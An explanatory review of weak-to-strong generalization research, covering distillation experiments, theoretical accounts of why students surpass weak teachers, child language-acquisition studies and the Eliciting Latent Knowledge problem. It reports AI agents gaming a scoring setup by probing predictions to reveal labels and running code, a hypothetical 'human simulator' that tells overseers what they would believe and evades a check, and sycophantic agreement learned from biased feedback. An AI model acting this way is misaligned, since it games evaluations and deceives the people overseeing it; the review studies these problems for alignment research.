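For example, suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of taking a step from 10% to 30%, and the student already takes that step 50% of the time. Imitation would pull the student down to 30%. The new reward would instead encourage the student to take the step even more often, because training made the teacher three times as likely to take it. With this method, the same student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a stronger student's from 72.5% to 77.6%.

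The teacher's change can be useful even when the teacher's final answers are worse than the student's. But the program that checked the teacher's work supplied the correct answers that drove this change, so the student benefited indirectly from reliable supervision.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, obtained a smaller gain without a checker. They compared the predictions of two ordinary models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and used the difference to shift an 8-billion-parameter student away from the worse model and toward the better one. The larger of the two models averaged 14.9% on four mathematics tests and the smaller 1.7%, while the student improved from 17.0% to 23.0%. On programming, the student gained only 1.2 points. In another of their experiments, a student rose from 17.0% to 51.8% on mathematics, but one of its teachers scored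 48.8% after reinforcement learning and so was much stronger than the student was at the start.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), Park, Bae and colleagues used a checker to judge whether the student's own answers were correct, and used the weak teacher only to strengthen some of the resulting adjustments. With this help, students matched their teachers after 33 to 67% fewer training updates than with one standard form of reinforcement learning, and then surpassed them.

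### AI agents search for better methods

The highest PGR reported in 2026 came from methods that AI agents developed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. The student had to predict which chatbot replies people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

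One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of case and combines this with the student's initial prediction. Suppose the student gives an 80% probability that reply A is better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time in such cases, whichever reply is better, Bayes' rule lowers the probability for A to 73%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, it falls to 31%. The student can therefore keep its own answer where the teacher is unreliable and adopt the teacher's answer elsewhere.

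The 97% probably overstates how well the best method would work in practice. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they chose their methods using scores based on correct answers, which a person supervising a more capable system would not have. Some agents also cheated. They changed single predictions to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels, and on a coding task they ran the programs instead of learning from the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

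Tests on other tasks provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, with its settings retuned, had a PGR of 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. A second method reached 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it is the one with a PGR of 78%, so the best method may not have been tested at this scale. They suspect the gain was small because they tried only one simple way of asking for the student's own opinions and didn't draw them out well enough.

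The best results on small open models are therefore close to those from training on correct labels, at least on some tasks. The other 2026 experiments also used open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so there is little evidence yet about whether the methods work on the most capable models.

### Are people's mistakes easier to predict?

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be when people supervise more capable systems. One reason is that the students had probably seen similar questions, with people's answers, in pretraining. Future systems may have abilities that no person has demonstrated in text, which could be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students surpassed their teacher without having seen image labels in pretraining.

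The more serious concern is that people's errors may be easier for a model to predict than a small model's errors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes common misconceptions and habits of judgment. They have had much less training in predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. A strong model that learns from people could therefore learn to give the answer a person would give instead of a better one.

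Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to each question, to match the teacher's answer. The student could then predict the teacher perfectly by reading the question. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Real supervisors' mistakes would be harder to predict, but nobody knows by how much. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise strong models to find out. EleutherAI and the 2026 experiments used small models as teachers instead.

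## Why would a model trained on a teacher's errors fail to copy them?

Most students in Burns's experiments became more accurate than their weak teachers, so they did not copy every mistake. This is surprising because training rewards a student model for predicting its teacher's labels, whether or not they are correct. With enough data, a student that can represent everything its teacher can should learn to reproduce the teacher's answers, mistakes included.

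A model could fail to copy its teacher's errors for the same reason a reader could learn correct grammar from a textbook full of typos. Suppose the reader considers only grammatical rules as explanations of the text. None of these rules predicts the typos, so the reader accepts that some sentences won't fit and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. This works because the typos are scattered, whereas the reader would learn a misspelling that was repeated on every page.

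The reader might still reproduce typos as often as they occur, much as adults do with random determiners. Decoding at temperature 0 would prevent this in a model, as long as the correct answer remained the most likely one.

### The case for imitation

A student may be unable to imitate its teacher even if it contains every hypothesis the teacher has. Suppose a weak teacher assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If the teacher labels each flip separately, its labels will look like flips of a fair coin. A strong student that contains both hypotheses, but not the hypothesis of a fair coin, can't match these labels. If the teacher instead used one hypothesis for every flip, its labels would be all heads or all tails, and the student could match them.

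Imitating a teacher can therefore take much more capacity than the teacher has, just as emulating an old games console takes a far more powerful computer than the console. But a large enough student will be able to represent a hypothesis that predicts the teacher exactly, and enough data will then favor that hypothesis over the truth.

A student can quickly come to favor imitating its teacher's errors. Suppose a teacher answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. If the labels are correct apart from unpredictable slips 10% of the time, the probability of getting these labels is 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the labels are exactly what this teacher would say, the probability is 1, which is about 130 trillion times higher. Even a student that initially considered imitation a trillion times less likely would now favor it by about 130 to 1.

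One proposed remedy limits the total influence of the teacher's labels. Ordinary learning treats each label as a fact. A softer update, known as virtual evidence, only shifts the odds, for example by doubling them. Softer updates alone only delay imitation, because many small shifts add up to a large one. The proposal therefore also requires each label to count for less than the one before, with the influence shrinking fast enough that the total never passes a fixed limit. If the labels in the example could never count for more than 50 full labels, they would favor imitation by a factor of only about 11 million. Imitation would still be behind by almost 90,000 to 1, however many labels the teacher supplied.

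A limit of this kind applies to good and bad patterns alike. The student could still learn a systematic error that takes only a few labels to pick up, and a limit strict enough to prevent that might also keep it from learning the task. So far the proposal is a sketch of what training should aim for, and no experiments have tested it. The rest of the theory is meant to explain why students often don't fully imitate their teachers under ordinary training, which has no such limit.

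### Errors the student can't express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it, under some strong assumptions. Pretraining has given the student a fixed set of features, and training on the teacher's labels adjusts only a simple final stage. The functions this stage can compute form a convex class, meaning that the student can also compute any weighted average of two functions in the class. The correct function belongs to the class, and the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher. If error is the average squared difference between answers, then

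student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 1.0 and the disagreement is 0.3, the student's error is at most 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their functions. The functions the student can compute form a convex region, meaning one without dents. This region contains the target but usually not the teacher. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher.

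The lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step toward the target would bring the student closer to the teacher. Because the region has no dents, that step would stay inside it, so the student could not have been at the region's closest point to the teacher. At exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance from teacher to target equal to the sum of the other two squared distances. At a wider angle, it is greater than their sum, so the inequality holds in both cases.

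In a small example, two questions both have the answer 2, and the student must give them the same answer because its features don't distinguish them.

| Teacher's answers | Student's answers | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The student copies only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. Scattered errors are hard to represent with a limited set of features, so they tend to disappear. A systematic error survives if the student can represent its pattern, as in the last row.

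Researchers can measure how much a student disagrees with its teacher without knowing any correct answers, which makes the result attractive for supervising a model whose work nobody can check. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, students improved by almost exactly the amount of the disagreement. But disagreement indicates improvement only if the student could have represented the truth. If the correct answers were 3 and 1 and the teacher got both right, the same student would still answer 2 and 2, and its disagreement would only reflect its own errors.

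The guarantee has extra error terms when the target lies slightly outside the student's class or the student has limited data. The term for limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. The convexity assumption also fails when training changes the student's features as well as its final stage, and Burns and colleagues got their better results by training both.

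Although a stronger student is more likely to be able to represent the truth, it can also represent more of the teacher's mistakes. The inequality still holds for such a student, but it guarantees a smaller improvement over the teacher because the two disagree less.

### Mistakes that conflict with similar cases

The student in the table had to give two questions the same answer. Real students are seldom so constrained, but many treat similar cases similarly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies how this tendency can correct a crude teacher's mistakes. The teacher is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule always treats the same review the same way, so its mistakes are not random.

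A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It then repeats all of the rule's mistakes and has to guess about reviews that contain neither word.

A student whose features reflect the meaning of a review can't copy the rule so easily. Suppose the rule labels "an incredible waste of time" positive, while nine reviews with much the same meaning are correctly labeled negative. If the student has to treat all ten alike, it matches more of the training labels by calling them all negative, including the mislabeled one. If nine of the ten labels were mistaken, the student would get the tenth review wrong too, for the same reason.

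Lang and colleagues require a property they call expansion, which means that wrongly labeled cases have many neighbors with correct labels. Their guarantee also requires the student to give a case and most of its neighbors the same answer, and the teacher to be right about more than half of the cases it labels in each class. They tested the guarantee by training a simple classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of sentences. The errors below are the worst from five training runs.

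| Reviews | Rule's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews the rule didn't label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. This difference matches the theory's prediction. Estimated expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which put upper limits of 5% and 37% on the student's error. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and one rule, and the researchers could only estimate expansion, partly by having GPT-4 paraphrase sentences.

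A student can correct systematic errors as well as random ones, as the student did with negative reviews, if its own features don't group the errors together. Anyone who counted two words could predict the rule's errors, but they were scattered among reviews with similar meanings. Correction fails when the student can pick out the mistaken cases, as the word counter could, or when most similar examples have the same mistake.

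### Complexity penalties

A student can also improve on a teacher that has fitted chance fluctuations in its own training data. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed this for ridge regression, which fits a linear function by minimizing

average squared error + λ × sum of squared weights

The second term is a complexity penalty, and a larger λ produces smaller weights.

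Suppose a task has independent features with equal variance, and the correct weights have an average square of 1. A teacher trained without a penalty misestimates each weight by a random amount whose average square is also 1, so its error is 1 per weight. A student trained on plenty of the teacher's labels with a penalty of λ = 1 halves each of the teacher's weights. Its error is 0.5² from the lost signal plus 0.5² from the remaining noise, or 0.5 in total. But if the teacher's own penalty had already halved the weights, the teacher's error would be 0.5, and a student that halved them again would have a larger error of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

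Moniri and Hassani prove that this holds generally for such tasks when the models and datasets are large. The best penalty for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its training labels multiplied by the ratio of features to training examples. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, no penalty lets the student outperform the teacher. If it is below, a student with more examples than features can always outperform the teacher with a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than features may need a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

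This removes random error that the teacher picked up from noisy training data, but not a wrong rule that it learned consistently. The benefit may also be smaller on right-or-wrong questions. For example, halving every weight makes a prediction less extreme but doesn't change its sign. A student that answers "yes" to positive values would therefore give the same answers as its teacher.

In a second analysis, Moniri and Hassani gave the student a penalty that was heavier on features that matter little for the task. This student can outperform even a teacher with the best possible uniform penalty, but the method requires good prior information about which features matter, which might come from the student's architecture or from pretraining.

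### Early stopping

Ending training early has a similar effect, because a network learns some parts of its teacher's output faster than others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) builds on work that Medvedev and colleagues published in 2025. Both studies use networks with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has few units but has learned the task as well as it can. The student is much larger, starts with its output weights at zero and trains on the teacher's answers.

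If the student learns some component of the teacher's output at speed ψ, then after time t it has learned this share of it:

1 − e^(−ψt)

Suppose the student learns the correct pattern at speed 1 and the teacher's errors at speed 0.01. At time 5, it has learned 99.3% of the correct pattern but only 4.9% of the errors, which amounts to about 0.2% of the teacher's squared error. By time 500, it has learned 99.3% of the errors too, so without early stopping the student ends up reproducing the teacher.

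These networks learn simple patterns faster than complicated ones. The teacher's errors depend on which random units it happens to have, and they lie mostly in complicated patterns near the limit of its capacity. Early stopping therefore keeps the student from learning errors that arise by chance in this way. It fails when the teacher's error is simple, like the wrong labels that Burns and colleagues put on the longest questions, or when the correct pattern takes as long to learn as the errors. Finding the best time to stop also requires correct answers, as it did in Burns's experiments.

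### Too few labels to copy the teacher

Each explanation so far gives the student some advantage, such as better features, a better penalty or a well-chosen stopping time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a student could outperform its teacher without such an advantage. Their student and teacher are linear models with the same features and training rule. Neither has a penalty, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the teacher, but only if the teacher labels a limited number of examples for it.

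With at least as many labeled examples as features, only the teacher's weights fit all the labels, so the student copies the teacher exactly and does no better. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit, and training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose the correct answer is the value of the first of two features, so the correct weights are 1 and 0, but the teacher's weights are 1 and 0.5. The student sees one example, with feature values 3 and 1, which the teacher labels 3.5. The student learns the smallest weights that give 3.5, which are 1.05 and 0.35. This removes almost a third of the teacher's error on the second feature but adds a small error on the first. If the features have variances of 9 and 1, the student's squared error is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the teacher. But a less typical example, with both features at 1, would have given the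 student weights of 0.75 and 0.75 and a squared error of about 1.1.

Whether the student beats the teacher on average depends on how unevenly the features vary. If they all vary equally, limited data weakens signal and error alike, and the student never does better. Zeinalpour and Najafi mostly consider the case where the *i*th feature has a variance of 1/i^α. They assume noise in the teacher's training data and let the number of labels grow in proportion to the number of features. For α between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher with any number of labels smaller than the number of features. For α between 2 and about 2.4, it also needs more than a certain minimum number of labels. With only a few labels, it often loses too much of the signal.

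The result confirms part of the argument for imitation, since enough labels eliminate the gain completely. In a second model, where the student has more features than the teacher, either the number of labels or the number of student features can limit copying. If both are large enough, the student again reproduces the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of real language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the gain even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

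A large gap in strength does not bring imitation on by itself. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, describe a student that could represent its teacher perfectly and fits all of its labels, but becomes almost perfectly accurate although the teacher is barely better than a coin toss. The teacher's answers contain a faint trace of the correct pattern, buried in errors that are spread thinly over a huge number of features. The student's features make the correct pattern stand out more, so over many examples the trace adds up faster than the errors do. If λ is the ratio of signal to noise in what a model has learned, its accuracy is

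1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

This student needs enough labels to pick up the signal, but far fewer labels than it has features. Wu and Sahai expect it to imitate the teacher once the labels greatly outnumber the features. They also find that a student with the same features as its teacher can't go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in this way. The teacher would repeat the errors that cancel out here, so they are not random noise, but they have no concentrated pattern that the student's features emphasize.

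### How large can the gain be?

Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student trained with early stopping can't have an error smaller than the square of its teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.01 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.0001 at best. The table gives three cases for inputs with d dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

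| Task | Teacher's error | Best student's error |
|---|---|---|
| One level of complexity, within the teacher's capacity | 1/d | 1/d² |
| Two levels, both within the teacher's capacity | 1/d³ | 1/d⁵ |
| Two levels, the smaller one beyond the teacher's capacity | 1/d | 1/d |

The first student reaches the limit. The second would need an error of 1/d⁶ to reach it, but by the time it has learned the more complicated part of the task, it has also picked up some of the teacher's errors on the simpler part. The third gains at most a constant factor, because the teacher's labels contain almost no information about the part the teacher couldn't learn. That teacher is quite accurate overall, so a teacher's low error rate doesn't guarantee the student a large gain. These results rely on an approximation that the researchers haven't fully proved for such networks, although it closely matches their simulations.

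How well the teacher learned from its own data matters just as much. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how fast the teacher's and student's errors fall as the teacher gets more training examples. They split the teacher's error into variance, which comes from noise in its training labels, and bias, which is everything else.

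- If the teacher has the best possible penalty and size, no student's error falls at a faster rate.
- If variance dominates because the teacher is badly tuned, a well-tuned student can always improve on the teacher's rate. This is true even if the teacher's error doesn't fall at all with more data.
- If bias dominates, the student can sometimes improve on the rate, but it needs more features than the teacher and a sufficiently smooth target.

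In the second case, the student can do far better than its teacher. For one kind of task that their formulas cover, the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate, in proportion to n^(−0.8), where n is the number of examples the teacher learned from. Ten times as many examples then reduce the student's error by a factor of about six, while the teacher's error stays the same. But this gain mostly makes up for the teacher's poor training, since a better-tuned teacher would have reached the same rate without a student.

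"Bias" in this analysis includes errors that come from the teacher's particular random units, so it isn't the same as systematic error. Oliveira and Paquette count those errors as variance. A student that reduces bias may therefore be removing errors that another teacher of the same size would not have made.

Wu, Chen and colleagues find that a student trained on unlimited labels from the teacher can improve on the teacher's rate only if it has fewer features than the teacher. A strong student with that much data loses its advantage, as the argument for imitation predicts. Their analysis does not cover early stopping, which lets even an infinitely large student outperform the teacher.

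### What the teacher never learned

Filtering out errors can't supply knowledge missing from the labels. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *What Makes a Strong Model?* for linear models that learn from one example at a time. The student inherits the teacher's errors in full in the parts of a task it has learned, but only a small fraction of them in the parts it hasn't yet learned. It therefore does best when the task depends on a few patterns that it learns early and the teacher's noise lies mostly elsewhere.

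Their guarantee that the student will outperform the teacher assumes that the teacher can represent the whole task. Suppose instead that the correct answer is the sum of two independent features and the teacher has access to only the first. The student has access to both, but the second has no effect on the teacher's labels, so the student learns to ignore it. More labels from this teacher won't help. The same student would have learned to use both features if it had been trained on correct answers.

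The student in this example starts knowing nothing, whereas the students in Burns's experiments had already learned a great deal from text. In their third analysis, Moniri and Hassani consider a student with useful knowledge from pretraining. The task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the teacher's labels and keeps the hard part from pretraining, so it can fill a systematic gap in the teacher's knowledge.

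This is probably closer to what happens in large language models than filtering alone. Some of the students in Uzunoğlu's experiments were ahead of their teachers before training, which filtering can't explain. But pretraining helps only if it has taught the student something better than the teacher's answers. A student pretrained on large amounts of the teacher's output could learn to mimic the teacher more easily than to solve the task.

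Prior knowledge may not survive long training either. Moniri and Hassani's networks update their first layer only once. In the example with two features, a student would gradually lose a correct initial weight on the second feature, because the teacher's labels make that feature look irrelevant.

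## Do these biases lead to the truth or only to simpler rules?

Whether a learner gains by adopting its teacher's most common answer depends on how often the teacher is wrong and whether the mistakes are all alike. If a teacher answers the same question 11 times, each time with a 70% chance of being right, a learner who adopts the majority answer will be right about 92% of the time. If the teacher is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the learner will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than copying one of the answers at random.

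| Number of answers heard | Teacher right 70% of the time | Teacher right 40%, always the same mistake | Teacher right 40%, three equally common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 45% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 63% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 99% |

In the last column, the learner adopts the most common answer, whether or not it has a majority, and breaks ties at random. Maximizing therefore improves on the teacher if the right answer is more common than any single mistake. Otherwise the learner does worse than the teacher, and more examples widen the gap.

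The calculation also assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and always repeats the same answer to each, a learner who picks the most common of 11 answers will also be right on 70%. To improve on this teacher, the learner has to compare related questions, which helps only if the mistakes are scattered among cases that the learner treats as similar. The learner must also be able to represent the target, a condition that applies to Charikar's inequality too.

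The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number, as Burns and colleagues also found. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that networks that learned to add long numbers could correct random errors in their training data, but did worse when trained on a model's own mistakes than on random errors at a similar rate. The model's mistakes followed a pattern, usually beginning near the leading digits.

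*SIMIT* (2026) measures this danger by comparing the label error rate on questions the student gets wrong with the rate on questions it gets right. Suppose a student misses 25% of questions and 20% of all labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, 80% of the questions the student misses still have a correct label. If the wrong labels all fall on questions the student misses, only 20% of those questions have a correct label, and most of the training on them reinforces the student's mistakes. Real supervisors may be closer to the second case. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that on complex writing tasks, the errors of language models and hurried people tend to be systematic because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases.

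### Word orders that children prefer

A learner may also favor a pattern that isn't the most common one. Culbertson and Newport (2015), in *Harmonic biases in child learners*, taught 48 English-speaking children aged 6 and 7 an invented language of two-word phrases, each with a noun and either an adjective or a numeral. Linguists call a language harmonic if adjectives and numerals go on the same side of the noun, as in "red birds" and "two birds". Half the children heard a mostly harmonic language, and the other half heard a mostly non-harmonic one. In every version, 75% of phrases of each kind followed the main order, and the other 25% reversed it at random.

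On average, the children did not regularize, since they used the main orders no more often than they had heard them. But individual children used their own preferred pattern about 85% of the time. One child had no preference. Of the other 47, 40 preferred a harmonic pattern, including at least 16 of the 23 who had heard a mostly non-harmonic language.

Children who switched usually kept the main order for adjectives and changed the numeral order to match. Some heard an order in 25% of numeral phrases and used it in about 85%. If the main orders count as correct, a child who always makes this change gets every adjective phrase right and every numeral phrase wrong. With equal numbers of each, that child scores 50%, and a child who matches the input scores 75%.

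*Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development*, a later study by the same researchers, removed the random variation, so the children never heard the order they switched to. Almost all the 4- and 5-year-olds still preferred a harmonic pattern, as did about half of the 6- and 7-year-olds. The younger children were less likely to change the order if they had learned the words well.

Culbertson and Newport suggest two explanations. A harmonic language needs one rule for word order instead of two, so the children may have preferred the simpler grammar. Alternatively, young children may not yet treat adjectives and numerals as different kinds of word, so they couldn't represent the target. English might also have taught them to put both on the same side of the noun, but *A Simple Explanation for Harmonic Word Order* notes that the preference appears even in people whose native language is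 non-harmonic.

The bias is a reasonable starting assumption for a child learning a natural language. In the sample of 851 languages that Culbertson and Newport cite, a child who knew where adjectives go and assumed that numerals go on the same side of the noun would be right for 79%. Children who grow up with one of the other languages, such as a Romance language, don't rearrange its phrases the way the children in the 2017 experiment did. They hear far more evidence before they start producing such phrases than the children in the experiment, who heard about a hundred phrases in half an hour.

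Even a little evidence can override a weak preference in adults. In *With or Without a System*, Holtz, Kirby and Culbertson (2025) showed 320 English speakers a picture and two videos that described it in gestures, then asked which video was better. About 62% preferred the object before its description ("cup, striped"), and 64% preferred the owner before the object ("vampire, hat"). Both orders are also common in the world's languages.

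In a second experiment, 200 adults first watched 16 examples, 75% of them in one order. They regularized the more common order just as much when it went against these preferences as when it agreed with them. Entropy fell by 0.22 bits on average, compared with the drop of about 0.05 bits expected if they had only matched the input. Adults therefore followed their own preference when they had no examples, and the majority order when they did. The children's preference for harmony was much stronger, so the result may not apply to them.

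### How children stop saying "goed"

A child who says "goed" has applied a good rule to a verb that doesn't follow it. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) explains such errors as failures of memory. Children have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, and they store irregular forms such as "went" separately. Retrieving the stored form blocks the rule, so a child who can't retrieve "went" applies the rule and says "goed".

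The expanded version of this study, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 11,521 irregular past tenses from the speech of 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5%, and the errors typically began after a long period of correct use. Children made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used more often, as the memory account predicts.

Parents rarely correct these errors directly. In one conversation that Marcus and colleagues quote, a child said "holded" three times, even though the adult said "held" in two of the questions in between. Under their account, children don't need corrections, because each "held" they hear strengthens the memory that will eventually block "holded".

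This can take a great deal of evidence. *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) recorded 8 to 10% of everything one boy, Brian, said and heard from age 2 to 3 years 2 months, then sampled at a similar rate for one week a month until he was almost 4. He got 7.8% of his irregular past tenses wrong overall, but 43.5% in the worst sample.

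Before Brian first said "goed" in the recordings, his mother had said "went" in them 1,040 times, so he had probably heard it more than 10,000 times. The recordings contain 11 errors and 192 correct uses of this verb, and the errors stopped after about two months. Errors with "come" continued for almost a year.

Maslen and colleagues doubt that weak memories can explain errors after so much correct input. Brian also said "droved" ten times, which he could hardly have done without recalling "drove". The researchers think children keep adding "-ed" because so many verbs are regular, and stop once they have heard each irregular form often enough. In either account, children can correct their errors by hearing more of their parents' speech, because their parents use the correct forms. Simon's parents gave him no such evidence against their vehicle handshape.

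### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, which can help or harm them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) explains that researchers credit this bias with keeping large networks from fitting chance details of their training data, but also blame it for shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer. For example, a network might learn to recognize water birds by the water behind them and then fail to recognize a duck in a field. The bias depends partly on design choices, such as the function each unit applies to its input.

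Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the amount of training data determines which rule a network learns. They treat learning as compression, where the network prefers the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits needed to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

The extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule would. With few examples, most of the bits go to describing the rule, so a simple rule needs fewer bits overall even if it is inaccurate. As examples accumulate, a complicated but more accurate rule eventually saves more bits than its longer description adds.

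They tested this by training networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits as above or below 5. In one version, the digit's color also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks relied on color when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the other version, small watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorized many different patterns. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples and on the watermarks when they had more.

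More data therefore made networks rely on the true cause in one case and abandon it in the other. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted each switch correlated at 0.976 with those observed. But real networks changed gradually instead of suddenly, and the test used small images with a few features that the researchers had designed. These results are strong evidence about this kind of task but weaker evidence about large language models.

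### Telling the truth or saying what people would say

A similar choice between rules arises when people train a model to answer questions about things they can't fully observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever happens. The model could have information about the tampering that never appears on camera, and the problem is how to train it to report such facts.

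The obvious method is to reward the model for matching people's answers about situations they understand, but two different rules would earn that reward. A "direct translator" reports what the model's internal information implies, while a "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the same video would believe. If people are right about every training case, both rules give the same answers in training. They differ when a camera has been tampered with, which is when people most need the truth.

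Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a model that says whatever the questioner is likely to believe would answer yes.

Which rule is simpler depends on the model. If the model already represents the fact in an accessible form, the direct translator only needs to read it off, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But the model's internal representation may be so unlike human concepts that translating it is very complicated. If the model also represents people's beliefs well, imitating their answers may be easier.

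Suppose the truthful rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rule for imitating people takes 5,000. People mislabel 2% of the training cases, and the imitation rule predicts all of these mistakes. Under the truthful rule, the mistakes look like random errors, which take an average of about 0.14 bits per label to encode. By the compression formula, the truthful rule therefore gives the shorter total description up to about 28,000 labels, and the imitation rule does after that. If all the mislabeled cases were removed, the truthful rule would give the shorter description for any number of labels.

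Removing mistakes from the labels is enough only if the truthful rule is simpler than imitation. If imitation is simpler, a learner that prefers simpler rules favors it from the start. It still does after the mistakes are removed, because both rules predict the remaining labels perfectly and imitation takes fewer bits to describe.

Another suggested way to favor the truthful rule, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward answers that vary more, since a person watching a video can't see hidden changes and so would often give the same answer. But a human simulator could defeat this by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the many situations that fit the video to describe. Its answers would then vary without being any more truthful.

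Pretraining can change which rule is simpler. Marty and colleagues argue that it makes a rule easier to learn if the model has already acquired the features the rule uses. Language models learn about both the world and people's beliefs, so pretraining may make it easier to learn either the truth or what people believe. EleutherAI similarly interprets weak-to-strong generalization as a case where the labels favor the weak teacher's rules of thumb, but the student starts with a stronger bias toward the truth. EleutherAI also warns that a student that repeatedly relabeled its own data might end up with whatever function its pretraining made easiest to learn, even if that function had nothing to do with the task.

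### What models learn from systematically wrong feedback

Burns's students imitated their teacher almost completely when each question gave away its answer. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, studied models that learn from biased feedback and tested a possible remedy. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. The training imitated an evaluator who likes agreement:

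| User's answer | Model calls it right | Model calls it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from case to case. If all values in this range were equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. Overall, the feedback therefore favored neither truth nor agreement.

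The model was right 52.6% of the time before training and 51.5% after ordinary training. Before training, nearly all its errors came from agreeing with wrong answers. When the feedback didn't distinguish between the two rules, the model kept its existing habit of agreeing.

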